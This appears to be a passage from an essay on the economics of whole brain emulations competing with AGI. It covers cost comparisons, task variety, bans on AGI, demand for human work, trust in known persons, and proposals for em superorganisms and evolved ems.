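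Susskind argues that people would keep some work even in that limit, because of comparative advantage. He imagines that the footballer Lionel Messi is also the world's fastest knitter. Messi still shouldn't knit for a living, because each hour of knitting would cost him an hour of football. Machines that are better at everything should likewise specialise in what they do best and leave some tasks to people, whose time would otherwise go to waste. (Susskind adds that the wages for those tasks might be too low to live on.)

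This protection doesn't extend to ems. People keep some work because a human brain can't be used to run AI, but the chips that run an em can. If a set of chips would earn $500 running AI and $400 running an em, the owner will run AI. An em will therefore get work only if it outperforms AI on some task using the same chips.

### One em or two thousand AI models

The 2026 memo that estimated the first em would arrive at least six months after superintelligent AI also compares the costs of the two. It starts from the $40,000 an hour it would cost to run one em on today's chips.

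| What is compared | Alternative | Em | Em's cost as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| An hour of professional work | $200 for a human | $8,000 to $40,000 | 40 to 200 |
| Chips in use | 8 to 16 for one copy of a leading AI model | 20,000 | 1,250 to 2,500 |
| A 2,000-word briefing | 3 to 9 cents for AI | About $120,000 for three hours | 1.3 million to 4 million |

None of these figures compares equal work. The hourly figure compares an em with a person, so it is relevant to AI only if AI costs no more than people do. The chip count ignores how much the chips produce, and future models may need more of them. At 100 chips per copy, an em would displace only 200 copies. A short briefing is close to what language models do best, and the few cents it costs don't include failed attempts or the time someone spends checking the result. But the em's price also leaves out the cost of the scan.

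If the cost of an em fell from $40,000 an hour to $20, the effect on its competition with AI would depend on the cause. Better chips would also make AI roughly 2,000 times cheaper, so the ratio of em costs to AI costs would hardly change. Ems would compete better with people, but not with AI.

If engineers had instead shrunk the em 2,000-fold, it would need ten chips, about as many as one copy of a leading model. It would still take three hours to write the briefing and charge $60, about 670 to 2,000 times the price of the AI version. The AI version is cheaper because a model that produces 50 tokens (word fragments) a second finishes the briefing in a minute, and its chips can serve several customers at once.

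Unreliable AI would change the result. If a human lawyer at $200 an hour has to spend 30 minutes checking the AI's briefing, the total is just over $100, and the em can write it for less, as long as nobody has to check her work. It is cheapest to have the AI write the briefing and an em spend half an hour checking it for $10, which is about 99 per cent of the total cost. Ems would therefore do best if AI were very cheap but not fully trusted. However, an AI that needs a person to catch its mistakes in most jobs is not yet AGI.

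### How much work variety could save

Hanson gives no figures for his rule about average advantage and variation, but it is easy to try some. Suppose that AI's cost advantage over ems, measured in powers of ten, follows a bell curve across tasks with a standard deviation of one. On about two-thirds of tasks, the advantage is then within a factor of ten of its typical value. If that typical value is 10^m, ems are cheaper on a share of tasks equal to

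Φ(−m)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

Ems' income also depends on how buyers respond to falling prices. If buyers spend the same amount on each task regardless of its price, ems' share of income equals their share of tasks. If buyers keep buying the same quantities, most of their money goes to the tasks that are still expensive. The last column below is for this second case, assuming that prices fall to the cost of production and that every task would cost the same if an em did it.

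| AI's typical cost advantage | Tasks that ems do more cheaply | Ems' share of income if buyers keep the same quantities |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 16 per cent | 54 per cent |
| 100 times | 2.3 per cent | 30 per cent |
| 1,000 times | 0.13 per cent | 11 per cent |
| 10,000 times | 0.003 per cent | 2 per cent |
| 1 million times | One in a billion | Less than 0.01 per cent |

On these assumptions, ems earn about a tenth of the income even when AI is typically a thousand times cheaper, because AI's cost advantage varies between tasks. But they earn most of the income only if AI is typically no more than about ten times cheaper and buyers hardly shift towards what has become cheap. The tenfold spread in AI's advantage is a guess, and the calculation leaves out human workers, who would compete for the same tasks. Ems would probably need some other help to dominate.

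### A lasting halt to AGI

A ban on AGI is the most obvious way to help ems, but it would have to cover the use of AI as well as its development. If governments stopped only development after AGI had arrived, existing systems could keep undercutting ems.

If the ban came before AGI, ems would have to arrive without AGI's help, which could take decades. A ban with a 5 per cent chance of collapsing each year has only a 21 per cent chance of lasting 30 years (0.95³⁰). At 1 per cent a year, the chance is 74 per cent.

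The memo gives a probability of about 1 per cent that the world agrees on a moratorium and that ems are useful for safety during it. Without one, it expresses doubt that companies would hold back AI that is better than ems and easier to improve. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* warns that partial emulations could help AI researchers, so authorities enforcing a moratorium would also have to police em laboratories.

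Hanson has described a halt that nobody would choose. In *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?*, he assumes that innovation is proportional to the size of the world economy, and that the economy will shrink when falling birth rates reduce the population. If it used to double every D years and then halves every H years, all the innovation still to come after the peak equals

D × log₂(1 + H/D)

years of innovation at the old pace of growth. With D at 24 and H at 60, that is about 43 years' worth. Adding 30 years before the peak makes 73, and his other birth rates give between 58 and 92. He thinks human-level AI will struggle to meet this deadline. But scanners and cell models need innovation too, so the same pause could stop ems.

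Ems might help keep an AGI ban in force, but only after somebody had built them. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman 2010) describes a scenario in which two distrustful countries inspect each other with joint teams of ems, copied from people loyal to each side. The inspectors could send only short, public messages. Their governments would regularly restore them to a saved state, so they couldn't carry secrets home or change their loyalties.

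### Customers and laws that insist on people

Some buyers may want a human mind for its own sake. In *What will be scarce?*, the economist Alex Imas expects spending to shift towards what he calls the relational sector, where human involvement is part of what the customer pays for. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that such work would stay scarce because humans are "naturally scarce". But ems would not be, because the owner of a popular therapist's em could run a million copies of her. This would remove the scarcity that supports a human therapist's fee.

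Evidence that buyers care about human origin is limited. *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets* (2026) draws on studies of handmade goods and AI art, and concludes that labelling work as human-made raises what people will pay only in "bounded domains". It finds no direct systematic evidence that human labour will become a status good, bought partly because it is expensive.

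In *Creative destruction*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested the idea in a small market with real money. Participants redesigned simple computer games by giving instructions to an AI coding agent, while another AI wrote its own instructions for the same agent. Buyers then said how much they would pay to play each new version instead of the original.

In the first study, buyers offered an average of 47 cents for the AI's games and 37 cents for people's. Professionals in creative industries did better than amateurs but worse than the AI. Telling buyers who had designed a game made no detectable difference. Across the studies, the AI's lead was 6.8 cents when buyers didn't know and 6.0 cents when they did. Buyers also couldn't tell the AI's games from people's. They gave the AI's games a 59 per cent chance of being human work and the human games 58 per cent.

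People may care much more about who judges or comforts them than about who designed a game they play for a minute. Susskind points out that chess is more popular than ever, even though computers have long beaten the best players, because spectators value human achievement. He also expects people to want a human involved in some moral decisions. But it is far from clear that a chess fan or a defendant would accept an em as human.

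Laws that reserve some jobs for humans could protect ems from competition with AGI, but only if the law regards ems as human, and Caplan thinks it won't. If it did, ems might be expensive to employ. On Econlib (2016), Mark Bahner asked how anyone could deny an em the minimum wage, and suggested using a machine without feelings instead. A court that accepted ems as judges might also object to their owners deleting them every evening. To dominate by this route, ems would need a legal status that let them hold jobs closed to AI while keeping them cheaper to employ than people.

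### Trust in a known person

An employer might prefer an em to an AI system because she knows the person it was copied from. A lawyer's 20-year record of honesty suggests how an em of that lawyer would behave, while an AI system's motives may be obscure. Shulman suggests learning more by putting copies through staged temptations and inspecting their software. The owner could then keep making new copies of the version that passed, and delete each one before its values had time to change.

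According to the memo, the em probably wouldn't deserve the trust, because slightly wrong emulation settings could leave her, in effect, drunk or insane. Even a perfect copy of an honest lawyer might not stay honest in circumstances as strange as an em's. Developers can also examine and test an AI system at length.

If employers trusted ems more than AI, ems would most likely work as overseers. Overseers do little of the work, but they could earn much of the income if everything else became nearly free, as in the briefing example. For that to happen, AI would have to remain untrustworthy after becoming generally capable, and ems would have to be cheaper than living overseers, whom employers can trust for the same reasons.

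### Ems that cooperate

Ems might also close the gap by getting better at their work. Shulman predicts the rise of "superorganisms", groups of related ems whose members will sacrifice themselves for shared aims. He thinks output might rise severalfold if such a group made all its spurs (copies that end after one short task) from an em at her most alert. The group could also try different teaching methods on millions of copies and build the next generation from the best. It wouldn't need patents to protect the resulting skills, because no member would sell unauthorised copies of herself. In a market where wages barely cover hardware, even a modest advantage would let superorganisms price other ems out.

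Hanson disagrees in *Shulman On Superorgs*. He argues that members of winning organisations share values closely within a team or firm but much less across a nation, because detecting and correcting differences takes a lot of resources. Relying on brief copies of one central em would reduce innovation, he says, because it may be impossible to merge what the copies learn on different jobs. He thinks property rights and contracts already provide most of the benefits. For example, an em could agree before being copied that the copy's life will end when it can't pay for its hardware.

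The dispute over which ems would defeat other ems matters less if AI is in the market. AI companies already run vast numbers of identical copies from one saved model and end each session when the work is done. A severalfold gain is also small compared with a cost difference of several hundredfold or more. In a discussion of Hanson's reply, *Robin Hanson on Carl Shulman's recent paper*, a commenter said that Hanson and Shulman both assume ems will be economically significant, which the commenter thought very unlikely.

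### Ems that evolve

A more radical proposal is to breed emulated brains for intelligence, using the same trial and selection that an editor could use to make small adjustments. Each of those adjustments might gain a few per cent, whereas breeding would aim to make each piece of work perhaps a thousand times cheaper. At a gain of 1 per cent a round, that would take 694 rounds. If each round includes a trial lasting one subjective year, run at five times human speed, the programme would last 139 years. At 10 per cent a round, it would take 73 rounds and just under 15 years, during which AI would presumably improve as well.

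Shorter trials would speed this up but would miss slow damage to judgement and values. Supporters of the idea recognise the danger, and some suggest long generations, so that each improved group has time to work out how to protect its values before the next round. But Shulman expects competition to favour changes that raise output at the risk of insanity.

The product might not be an em. Another reader on Econlib proposed using parallel evolution to discover what makes copied minds intelligent and what makes them human, then removing the human part. Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* describes a darker version, "The Mindless Outsourcers", in which uploads gradually replace parts of themselves with more efficient standard modules until no conscious person is left. Anna Salamon, in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, also doubts that emulation is a stable end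 point, though she thinks it may help people build safe AI.

A descendant that does the lawyer's work for a thousandth of the cost no longer behaves as her brain would, so it is not an em in the strict sense, even if it started as a scan of her. It isn't engineered AI either, so it's debatable whether its earnings would count toward the dominance of ems or of AI. It would also lose the customers who wanted a human and the employers who trusted the lawyer, so it would have to compete with AI on price and quality alone.
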